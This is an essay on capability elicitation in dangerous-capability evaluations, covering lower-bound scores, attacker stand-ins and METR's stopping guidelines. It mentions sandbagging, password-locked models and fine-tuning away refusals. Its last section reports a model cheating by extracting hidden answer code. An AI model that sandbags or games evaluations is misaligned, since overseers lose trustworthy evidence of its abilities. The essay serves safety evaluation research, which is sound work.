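# Why There Is No Accepted Rule for When to Stop Eliciting an AI Model's Capabilities

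## What capability elicitation is and what a stopping rule would have to do

Capability elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a trained AI model can give on a task. Companies that develop large models, and the outside groups that test them, do this largely for safety reasons, to learn whether a model could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model's first answer to a plain question is poor evidence of this, because the same model may fail a task when an evaluator simply asks for the answer and succeed when given better instructions, software tools or more computing. An evaluator therefore has to try to draw out a dangerous ability before reporting that the model lacks it. At some point the evaluator has to stop trying and write the report, and the field has no accepted rule for when.

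### How a dangerous-capability evaluation runs

Evaluators start by working out who might use the model to do harm, how they would do it, and how much damage they could cause. From this they derive a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that meaningfully increases the harm an amateur can do by helping them build a biological weapon. Someone then has to decide which weapons count and how large an increase is meaningful, which they say takes an enormous amount of work.

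Evaluators can't test that ability directly, because a full test would mean building the weapon. They choose proxy tasks, which are safer exercises whose results should track the dangerous ability. These may be multiple-choice questions about, for example, synthesising a pathogen, open questions that a person grades, practical tasks the model does with software tools, or trials that measure how far people get on a difficult task with the model's help. The evaluators also decide which score corresponds to the threshold.

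The evaluators then elicit the model's capabilities, score the results, and compare the score with the mark they set. If the model reaches the mark, the developer needs safeguards, such as monitoring users, limiting access, or tightening security around the files that contain the model. If it falls short, the developer can make a negative capability claim, a report that the model does not reach a stated capability threshold. Shah and colleagues call the argument that rests on such a claim an inability safety case, where a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Evaluators cannot run these tests constantly during training, so developers usually set the mark some distance below the real threshold to leave themselves time to prepare.

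In a hypothetical case, evaluators worry that a model could help petty criminals break into company networks. They assemble 40 break-in exercises on practice computers and set the threshold at 20 solved. Given only a plain instruction, the model solves six.

### Four families of elicitation method

The easiest next step for the evaluators is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives. They might tell the model to reason step by step and show it two solved exercises before giving it a new one. They can also build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in repeated steps. With a scaffold, the model can run a command on the practice computer, read the error message and try something else.

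Another family of methods raises test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In the invented case, they might raise the limit for an exercise from one million tokens to ten million, or let the model make fifty attempts and keep the best. The last family is fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrow set of examples. Evaluators might fine-tune the model on a few hundred written-up break-ins, or on examples that train away its habit of refusing to help with them. Removing refusals matters because people who steal a model, or download one that its developer has published, can do the same. Shah and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test a version whose abilities no safeguard suppresses.

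Evaluators can combine all of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, tools and several AI agents working together.

Suppose the scaffold takes the model from six solved exercises to 13, more compute takes it to 16, and fine-tuning to 18. Real gains can be far larger. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, cites a 2024 finding by the evaluation group METR that, on certain tasks that models carry out with tools, the choice of elicitation method mattered much more than the choice between versions of a model. The audit concludes that a capability claim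 with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". In the invented case, 18 is two short of the mark, and the evaluators have to judge whether the model has reached its limit or whether better elicitation would raise its score.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A single success can settle whether a model has a capability, but no number of failures can. If the model breaks into a practice computer once, and nobody had leaked it the solution, then it has the ability, even if it fails later. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt, scaffold and number of tokens. The model may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been confusing, the scaffold may have cut off a long output, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*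 (2024) cites an experiment in which van der Weij and colleagues showed that people can train a model to sandbag.

Chance alone can make a model appear to lack an ability. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average will still fail a hundred attempts in a row about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a software package that keeps sampling until its estimate of the success rate is precise enough. When that estimate falls below 1%, the package makes its test for stopping five times stricter, so that a rare success is more likely to turn up. This stopping rule determines how often to repeat one set-up, but most of the difficulty with elicitation is in knowing whether a different prompt or a better scaffold would have worked, which the rule doesn't address.

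A little notation makes the point exact. Let *S(m)* be the model's score under elicitation method *m*, and let *T* be the collection of methods that the evaluators tried. What they report is the highest *S(m)* for any *m* in *T*. Other people, whether a criminal gang, a university laboratory or the same evaluators a year later, may have a wider collection *W*, which contains everything in *T* and more besides. Adding options can never lower a maximum, so the best score over *W* is at least as high as the best score over *T*. The difference between the two is the elicitation gap:

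*G* = (best score over *W*) − (best score over *T*) ≥ 0

If someone outside the evaluation has a method that yields 23 solved exercises, then *G* is 5 and the decision was wrong. The evaluators cannot calculate *G* from their own results, because it depends on scores for methods they never ran. A measured score is therefore a lower bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for hacking, concludes that developers should publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose the conditions of elicitation, so that others know what the developer did and did not test.

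The bound applies to the score on the tasks, but not in the same way to the danger the model poses, since practice computers may be easier targets than real networks with people defending them. A model could solve 23 exercises and still be of little use to a criminal. Developers can fairly point to this as a margin of safety, though they seldom know its size.

Because of this asymmetry, evaluators need a stopping criterion, a rule for when they may end elicitation and make a negative capability claim, only when they want to report a negative. If their model reaches 20, they can stop at once and report it.

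### What a stopping criterion should deliver

A usable criterion has to meet four requirements. The first is that evaluators can apply it using only what they can observe. "Stop once the elicitation gap is smaller than two exercises" fails this requirement because evaluators can't observe the gap.

Meeting the criterion must also support the claim the developer then makes. A rule such as "stop after two weeks" is easy to apply, but two weeks of failure in a laboratory are weak evidence that criminals with a year to try would also fail.

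A stopping rule should lead two competent teams testing the same model to stop at about the same point. A rule such as "stop when experienced staff consider the effort reasonable" does not ensure this, because the stopping point depends on who the staff are.

The criterion also has to hold for as long as people rely on the claim. A team that has tried every method known in March has good grounds for a claim about what the model can do in March, but customers may still be using the model in December, and anyone who downloaded a copy can keep using it for years.

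These requirements conflict. Hours, tokens and attempts are easy to count, and two teams can count them in the same way, but the totals are weak evidence of what an outsider with a new idea would get from the model. A rule based on the model's best possible performance would support the claim very well, but nobody can observe that performance.

The same problem appears in the literature on safety cases. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) requires elicitation that brings performance close to the model's "ceiling", or a known way to extrapolate from the observed score to the ceiling, for instance from how fast elicitation techniques have improved. This is the right requirement for such a safety case, but the paper also calls the science of elicitation nascent and reports no agreement on what measures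 would suffice against a very capable model willing to sandbag.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, focuses on what reviewers can check. It recommends that evaluators document their elicitation, give transcripts of individual runs to independent reviewers and follow outside guidelines where these exist. These practices would help different teams work alike, but they don't settle how much elicitation is enough. The template acknowledges that even thorough fine-tuning is limited evidence, because better training examples might have produced better performance.

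*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. Two teams can hardly apply a stopping rule the same way if one may not know what the other tried.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in April 2025 that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no clear boundary. They mention the conservative option of putting in more effort than an attacker would, but doubt that this is worthwhile. They conclude that "it remains an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate".

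One objection to their argument is that even if some improvement is always possible, a large one may not be. If each new method adds less than the one before, evaluators could reasonably stop when the gains become small. But small gains from the methods already tried don't rule out someone else finding a different kind of method that adds much more, as the 20-fold improvement on the cybersecurity benchmark suggests.

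Later statements from other sources point the same way. According to the Singapore agenda of June 2025, current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra wrote that the industry still lacked shared technical standards for managing the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and the subject was wider than elicitation, since loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. Still, an industry with no shared standards for managing that wider risk is unlikely to have settled how to handle elicitation.

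### What rests on a negative claim

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already relies on claims of this kind when it assesses risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The first claim in the report's argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

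METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic's argument that the risk is low starts from what its models cannot do covertly, so an unnoticed elicitation gap would weaken its first step.

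Elicited scores need not be the only evidence for such a judgment. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its models might automate research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of such reports is useful evidence because many users will try things that no evaluator thought of, but it is available only after release, too late for a developer deciding whether to release.

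By the autumn the margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on extensive non-public data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to speeding up AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

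## Enough compared with what

An evaluator who claims to have done enough elicitation could mean that the work reached the model's true ceiling, the best score any method could ever get from it. The evaluator could also mean that the work matched what a particular attacker could get from the model, or that it used the methods known today. The same test results can support one of these claims and not the others.

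AI companies make all three comparisons in their safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has examples of each. Amazon aims for the ceiling, running "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of its models' dangerous capabilities. Microsoft wants evaluators to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers it worries about. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses current methods as its standard, calling for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". OpenAI combines all three in one passage, writing that its tests should approximate the "full capability" that the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the "best presently-available scaffolds".

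### The best score at a given price and date

Some notation helps to keep these apart. As before, *S(m)* is the model's score under elicitation method *m*. The method set at date *t* is all the elicitation methods known to anyone on that date, including those that a company keeps to itself. A method can be a combination, such as one scaffold with one set of fine-tuning examples, and its cost covers the staff time, computing and data it takes. Then:

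*A(B, t)* = the highest *S(m)* for any *m* in the method set at date *t* that costs at most *B*

*A* rises or stays level as the budget *B* grows, because anyone with more money can still use the cheaper methods. The same is true as time *t* passes, because people keep the old methods and add new ones.

Apart from sampling error, an evaluator who has spent *B* by date *t* can score at most *A(B, t)*, because the evaluation's methods are among those available within that budget. Scores vary from run to run, so a team that tries thirty set-ups and reports the highest score is partly reporting luck. Rerunning the winning set-up corrects for that, but not for better methods the team never ran.

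Nobody can calculate *A(B, t)*, because each part of its definition poses a problem. The set of methods has no boundary, so a team cannot work through all of it. The date *t* keeps moving after the developer has made its claim. And *B* needs a unit, but there is no agreed way to convert between an expert's week, a thousand dollars of computing and a good set of training examples.

The ceiling is the level that *A* approaches as *B* and *t* grow without limit. An attacker with budget *b* who acts on date *u* can get at most *A(b, u)*. A team that has used today's methods well has come close to *A(B, t)* for its own budget and today's date.

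### One set of scores, three verdicts

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold of 50% on a set of 100 hacking tasks. The model scores 12% with careful prompting, 31% with a scaffold and 44% after fine-tuning, and the work has cost $200,000. Can the developer report that the model is below the threshold?

The elicitation so far is not enough to support a claim about the model's ceiling, because these scores are no evidence that 44% is near it. The scaffold added 19 points, and fine-tuning added 13, about two thirds as much. If the next method again added two thirds as much as the one before, the score would rise by nine points to 53%. Gains need not follow that pattern, and the next method might add nothing.

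A developer can still get a verdict by adding a margin to the score. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy, argues that evaluations give a lower bound when their purpose is to find an upper one. It says developers should therefore add a buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would yield. OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* still treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, but the company also commits to safety margins and reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

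In the invented case, the model passes with a buffer of five points, which gives 49%, but not with a buffer of seven, which gives 51%. The result depends on the size of the buffer, which is an estimate of the elicitation gap, and the developer cannot observe that gap.

If the claim is about an attacker, the answer depends on which one. An amateur who can reach the model only through the company's website and cannot build a scaffold would presumably get about 12%, which leaves a comfortable margin. A criminal gang with a stolen copy of the model and $200,000 to spend would get perhaps 44%, which leaves a margin of six points. For a state agency with $20 million, the test is only weak evidence of how much it could get out of the model.

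If the claim is about today's methods, the developer has to show that its evaluators used the best methods known in March. The claim would fail if a university group had published a better scaffold in February and the evaluators never tried it, even if that scaffold turned out to add nothing. If the evaluators missed nothing important, they could say that the model stays below 50% with March's methods at a cost of up to $200,000. That is a much narrower claim than most readers would take from a safety report, and it becomes outdated unless the developer retests periodically.

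The attacker's version looks the most useful of the three. It sets a finite target, it concerns the people who might do the harm, and the European code includes a duty to match misuse actors. But it works only if evaluators can show that they did at least as well as the attacker would.

### A team that stands in for the attacker

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a careful account of how to show this. It separates two tasks that use much the same tools. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what human adversaries could get from a model through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do in use, when it meets inputs that "unlock" dangerous behaviour it never showed in testing.

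When the attacker is human, the developer tests the model with a stand-in at least as dangerous as the attacker, usually a team of testers. If the team cannot get the model to do something, the attacker presumably can't either. The team's 44% is a lower bound on the model's ceiling but an upper bound on what any weaker team would get.

Money alone does not make the testers a stronger stand-in for attackers. Their score is at most *A(B, t)*, and an attacker with less money may find a method they did not try. So the testers also have to be better at finding methods than all the relevant attackers combined, since only one attacker has to succeed.

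Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. They don't fall behind when researchers elsewhere publish a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, because they can read the same papers. Redwood thinks the assessment comes down to comparing labour and skills, as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed.

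This seems right for lone terrorists, who are few and mostly not machine-learning engineers. Redwood admits that it stops working if a developer publishes its model and elicitation methods later improve radically. The whole field would be making those improvements, and a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Redwood suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods change, but a developer can act on a bad result only while the model is still on its own servers.

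Once a model is published, terrorists can also use the research community's work on it. A terrorist who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model can download a copy that someone else has fine-tuned. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A hundred contractors may well be more skilled than any lone terrorist and still not match the work that terrorists can get for free.

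Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested the stand-in idea in practice before the company released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. They imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, and assumed that this adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as the adversary, they trained the model until it almost never refused harmful requests, and trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises.

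The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Because the researchers named their adversary and gave a rough budget, an outsider can dispute the choice. Their estimate of *A(B, t)*, though, covers only a few million dollars and the methods of mid-2025, and it is limited by their own skill. They also wrote that they wanted to understand the "ceiling for adversarial misuse", and their title refers to a worst case. But a state could spend more, and anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can apply methods developed after the test.

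Small budgets can mislead as well. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker the equivalent of one data-centre chip running for eight hours, and no outside help. This raised an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% from its starting point. The exercises came from a competition for high school students, so the result is poor evidence about attacks on hardened networks. It does suggest that *A* can rise steeply at small budgets, and that 12% would be too low a guess for the amateur in the invented case if that person obtained the model itself.

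### Matching the attacker or outspending them

Shah and colleagues define the aim of elicitation as finding the score that someone could reach with an amount of improvement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They also consider a stricter rule, under which evaluators put in more quality-weighted effort than the attacker probably would. For example, if an hour from an engineer who has built scaffolds for years is worth five from a beginner, ten weeks of the engineer's time count for more than forty weeks of the beginner's.

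They think this rule is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. They don't explain why, but one argument for their view is that people who are good at elicitation are scarce, and a developer might reduce risk more by having them build safeguards than by having them raise a test score by a few more points.

However, evaluators who only match an attacker's ability may still get a lower score than the attacker does. Suppose the evaluators and one criminal gang are equally good and search independently. Each is equally likely to get the higher score, so the evaluators' result is an upper bound on the gang's only half the time. With nine such gangs, the evaluators beat all of them only one time in ten. The shortfall may be small, but in the invented case the verdict holds only if it is under six points.

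A developer can cheaply spend more on elicitation than an amateur attacker would, and has little excuse for not doing so. Outspending a state may be impossible. The doubt about whether outspending is worth the money applies to the attackers in between, such as well-funded criminal groups.

### Choosing the attacker

All of this assumes that the developer has said who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared how twelve AI developers describe attackers in their safety policies. Magic is unusually precise. For one hacking threat, it describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have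 mostly published nothing of the kind, although they cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public.

Zhang points out that several of these companies also promise realistic testing, but nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it should resemble. For instance, the attacker's time and money determine whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred. Zhang wants developers to describe each attacker by skill with AI, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and to commit in advance to elicitation that matches that description. For an attacker with basic skills, evaluators might try only prompts that get round refusals. For an expert, they would add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolds.

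Committing to an attacker profile in advance matters because the choice of attacker can determine the verdict. In the invented case, a developer would report 12% if it chose the amateur and 44% if it chose the gang, for the same model, so a developer that wants to release has a reason to choose the amateur. Publishing the profile at least lets outsiders see the choice and object to it.

Outspending a strong attacker is expensive. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, where the attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. To outspend that team, evaluators would need millions of dollars for this one threat, and would need them again for each new model. Zhang warns that evaluators who spend trivial sums may systematically underestimate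 what such attackers can do.

### When the threat is the model itself

Anthropic also lists a threat that involves no attacker, in which an AI system with access to sensitive assets carries out sabotage, deliberately or not. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant for this kind of threat. Evaluators have no attacker's budget to match, because the model might do in use what it failed to do in the test, without anyone trying to elicit it.

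When the stand-in has to replace the model instead of a person, Redwood Research suggests building a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might, for example by training it to do its best on the dangerous tasks. To argue that this has worked, a developer would list reasons the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of imitating how a person would answer, and then argue that training has removed each one or that it was unlikely to begin with.

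Sandbagging is the hard case. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, collusion. It may be unable to collude, or it may be sandbagging on that task alone, which would make sense because collusion is so useful to a model with its own aims. If it is sandbagging, the five training tasks would not have exposed this, so training would not have removed it. Hiring more contractors than there are terrorists does not help here. The evaluators have to work out why the model failed.

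## Stopping when the fixable failures run out

Evaluators can often tell why a model failed by reading the record of what it did. If the scaffold cut off the task instructions halfway through, the failure isn't evidence about the model's ability, and they can fix the bug and run the task again. If the model had everything it needed but misunderstood the chemistry, more elicitation may not help. In March 2024 METR published guidelines with a stopping rule based on the difference between these two kinds of failure, probably the most complete written attempt at such a rule.

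METR wanted the guidelines to produce a score that reflects what people could plausibly get from a model with a moderate amount of further work, rather than the most the model could ever do, and to spare evaluators from doing all that work themselves. It had in mind tests of autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks on a computer without help, but expected the method to suit other capabilities too.

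### Sorting the failures

The evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they build a scaffold that can handle tasks too long for the model's context window. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. Then they examine the model's failures and sort them into three kinds.

A spurious failure doesn't reflect a limit on the model's underlying ability, and it has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. METR's examples include a bug that truncates the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left.

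A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a tricky technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in the task.

METR calls the remaining kind of failure a tradeoff because it is easy to fix on one task, but the fix might hurt performance on others. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would fix that failure but could cause another on a task where care helps.

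METR gave some tests for telling a bad habit from a lack of ability. A habit counts as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. A model that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are meets the last condition, but one that sometimes assumes they are easier and sometimes harder does not.

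### The practice loop and the final test

The evaluators need two sets of tasks, one for practice and one held back for the final test. They find the most important causes of failure on the practice tasks, fix the spurious ones, and try to reduce the others by training the model or improving the scaffold. Then they run the practice tasks again and repeat the process.

Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and have also done one of two things: addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types emerge once those are gone. Addressing a real failure only requires a good-faith attempt to remove it. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes of METR described the result as more like a protocol than a benchmark, because it includes clearing the spurious failures from the practice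 tasks before anyone runs the final test.

Evaluators also read through the new failures from the final test. When they find a spurious one, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch over it and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success. They let real failures stand, but they can treat tradeoffs in either of two ways. They can correct them during the final test, as if they were spurious, or let them stand after a reasonable effort to fix them on the practice tasks.

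In the invented case of the 40 break-in exercises, the mark is 20 and the model has solved 18. Suppose the evaluators practised on other exercises and used these 40 as the final test. They read the 22 failed runs and find that in two the scaffold cut off a long output, and in one the model refused to continue. If they count those three as successes, the model has 21 and is over the mark. The evaluators can do this without inventing a better method, because they are crediting the model with what an easy fix would probably have achieved.

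That credit can be too generous, since a run that stopped at a truncated output might have hit a real obstacle later. METR acknowledged that its guidelines could overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. Fixing the problem and letting the run continue avoids much of this, but it takes more labour.

METR also listed warning signs. Failures on relatively easy tasks may mean the elicitation was poor. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final test may mean the evaluators fitted their scaffold too closely to the practice tasks. If the score falls a lot after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

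### What the evaluators declare

At the end, the evaluators sign declarations that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they added is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time. METR tried to estimate the size of this margin in separate experiments. In a companion protocol for testing autonomy, METR reduced the standard for adequate elicitation to whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score.

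The word "predictably" means that evaluators only have to warrant that no known approach would reliably bring a large improvement. METR conceded in a footnote that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week, and it did not ask evaluators to rule that out.

Evaluators can therefore sign the declaration honestly if they had no way to identify the best method in advance, even when their result is well below *A(B, t)*, the best score anyone could get with the same budget and today's methods. This is a sensible limit on what one team can promise, but it gives weak protection once a model is public.

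METR proposed checking both declarations later. Ideally, another team would try to improve significantly on the evaluators' score, and someone would compare the model's later performance with the evaluators' projection. This would turn statements of belief into testable predictions, and over several models a team would build a track record of its predictions.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using the method, and it had no experimental evidence that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to elicitation as it expected.

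### Two weeks with o1

Later that year METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. METR followed a method from an August 2024 research update, so this was not a formal trial of the guidelines. But the outcome again depended on whether the remaining failures were fixable.

According to the first of the system cards that OpenAI published about the models' testing (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and a later version of o1-preview on 3 September. It tested them until 9 September, so it had two weeks with the early o1-preview and six days with the later one. The card is dated 12 September.

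The o1 models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback with a basic scaffold. METR adapted the scaffold so that the o1 models gave advice to other models. The resulting agents matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, running on METR's standard scaffold. The changes aimed at o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold suited o1-preview badly rather than that METR had found a generally better one.

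METR declined to put a confident upper limit on the abilities of the models it tested, even though o1-preview, judging by scores alone, was no more capable than a model already on sale. The models reasoned and planned well, and a little work on the scaffold had helped a lot. Many failures still looked fixable, and METR judged that only a small proportion of o1-preview's reflected fundamental limits. It expected more computing or a small amount of fine-tuning to raise the results.

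Much the same happened with o1 itself. METR tested a checkpoint saved before the model was final, and OpenAI (2024) reported the results in a second card on 5 December. On a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. After METR tailored the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step, it performed about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt.

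Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Some may have occurred because METR did not know what tool-calling format OpenAI had used in training. The model had also solved a reasoning task that METR had seen no public model solve. METR therefore did not regard its result as a good upper bound on the model's capabilities.

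If 70% of a model's failures are spurious, its score is very uncertain. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 runs and 42 of those failures are spurious. If evaluators count all 42 as successes, the score rises from 40 to 82. If only half of the 42 turn out to be easy to fix and evaluators count only those, it rises to 61. A developer with a threshold of 70 would reach opposite conclusions from the two scores.

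I count this as a success for the idea behind the guidelines, though a limited one.

Under the guidelines, evaluators can't stop while spurious failures remain, so METR made no claim that the models fell short. But nobody had to wait for METR to finish, and in the December card OpenAI rated o1 as low risk for autonomy based on its own tests, which it described in the same card as a lower bound.

### Fixable in whose judgement

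Spurious failures and tradeoffs are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. METR's detailed lists count giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but abandoning a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff. Using only a few of the available tools, even where they fit badly, is a spurious failure, while generally picking the wrong tool is a tradeoff. Two careful people could classify the same transcript differently, and only one of them might give the model credit for the run.

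Differences in skill make the problem worse, because a failure counts as real only if it has no obvious fix, and what is obvious depends on the evaluator. An engineer who has built scaffolds for years may see at once how to help a model that loses track of a long task. A less experienced team would, in good faith, record the same failure as real and report a lower score, making the model look safer.

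The rule also works only on failures that someone recognises. METR acknowledged that evaluators might underestimate a model if some limitation has an easy fix but never shows up as a specific failure. For example, a model might work through a break-in exercise competently but follow a mediocre plan and run out of ideas. The transcript would contain no bug or refusal, so the evaluators would probably call the failure real, though the model might have succeeded with a scaffold that made it compare several plans first.

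Sandbagging can look the same, because a reader can mistake a model's deliberate error in a hard calculation for a lack of ability. METR suggested, but did not firmly require, trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to act less able than it is unless it sees a password. If the evaluators recover the hidden ability without the password, that is some evidence that their procedure would expose sandbagging.

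METR also lets a team stop after addressing the top five causes of failure. It needed some such limit because the loop might otherwise never end, and it wanted a small team to be able to finish in about a month. But new types of failure often emerge because the model is now getting further into its tasks, which may well mean that its score is still rising. A team that stops for this reason has finished its allotted work without running out of fixable failures.

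### What an outside reader can check

The best reply to the charge that these judgements are subjective is that they are on record. Under the guidelines, evaluators summarise why each run failed, and a third-party reviewer can compare the summaries with the transcripts. The reviewer checks that each failure is real, is a tradeoff, or is excused for one of a few listed reasons, such as not having appeared on the practice tasks. The reviewer could easily catch a developer that labels refusals as real failures.

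This answers much of the objection. Two teams may still draw the line in different places, but a reader can see where each drew it and recalculate the score.

However, a reviewer can only check runs that exist. If nobody tried the scaffold that compares several plans, no transcript shows it working. In the later check, a second team trying to beat the score can use methods the first team didn't try, but if it fails, it may also have missed a better method. That check may also happen only after release.

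### METR's practice in 2025 and 2026

METR continued to read failed runs by hand. In November 2025 it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. The time horizon, the evaluation's main measure, is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

METR staff had reviewed many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found some that seemed spurious, because the task was ambiguous or assumed tools the model did not have. Removing seven problem tasks raised the estimate by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is highly biased, because its staff investigated only the failures. They would have missed any task that was unfairly easy.

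It did not try to remove every spurious failure, and expected that doing so would raise the figure further. It stopped because it judged that the increase would not change the verdict. It had projected that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, and it thought the dangers it was assessing needed more than that. This amounts to a different stopping rule, under which evaluators may stop when any plausible error is smaller than the distance to the threshold. The rule is efficient while that distance is large, but it would give no answer in the invented case, where the score is 18 and the mark is 20.

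METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, which METR said it had not verified. This is close to the first declaration in the guidelines, except that it comes from the company. The company is better placed to know whether it is true, but it also has more to gain from a low score.

METR still had little time. It first got access on 4 November and learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. It collected its main results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers against treating the exercise as formal oversight. The outside reviewer that the guidelines call for would need more independence than METR had.

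By June 2026 successes had become as hard to classify as failures. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

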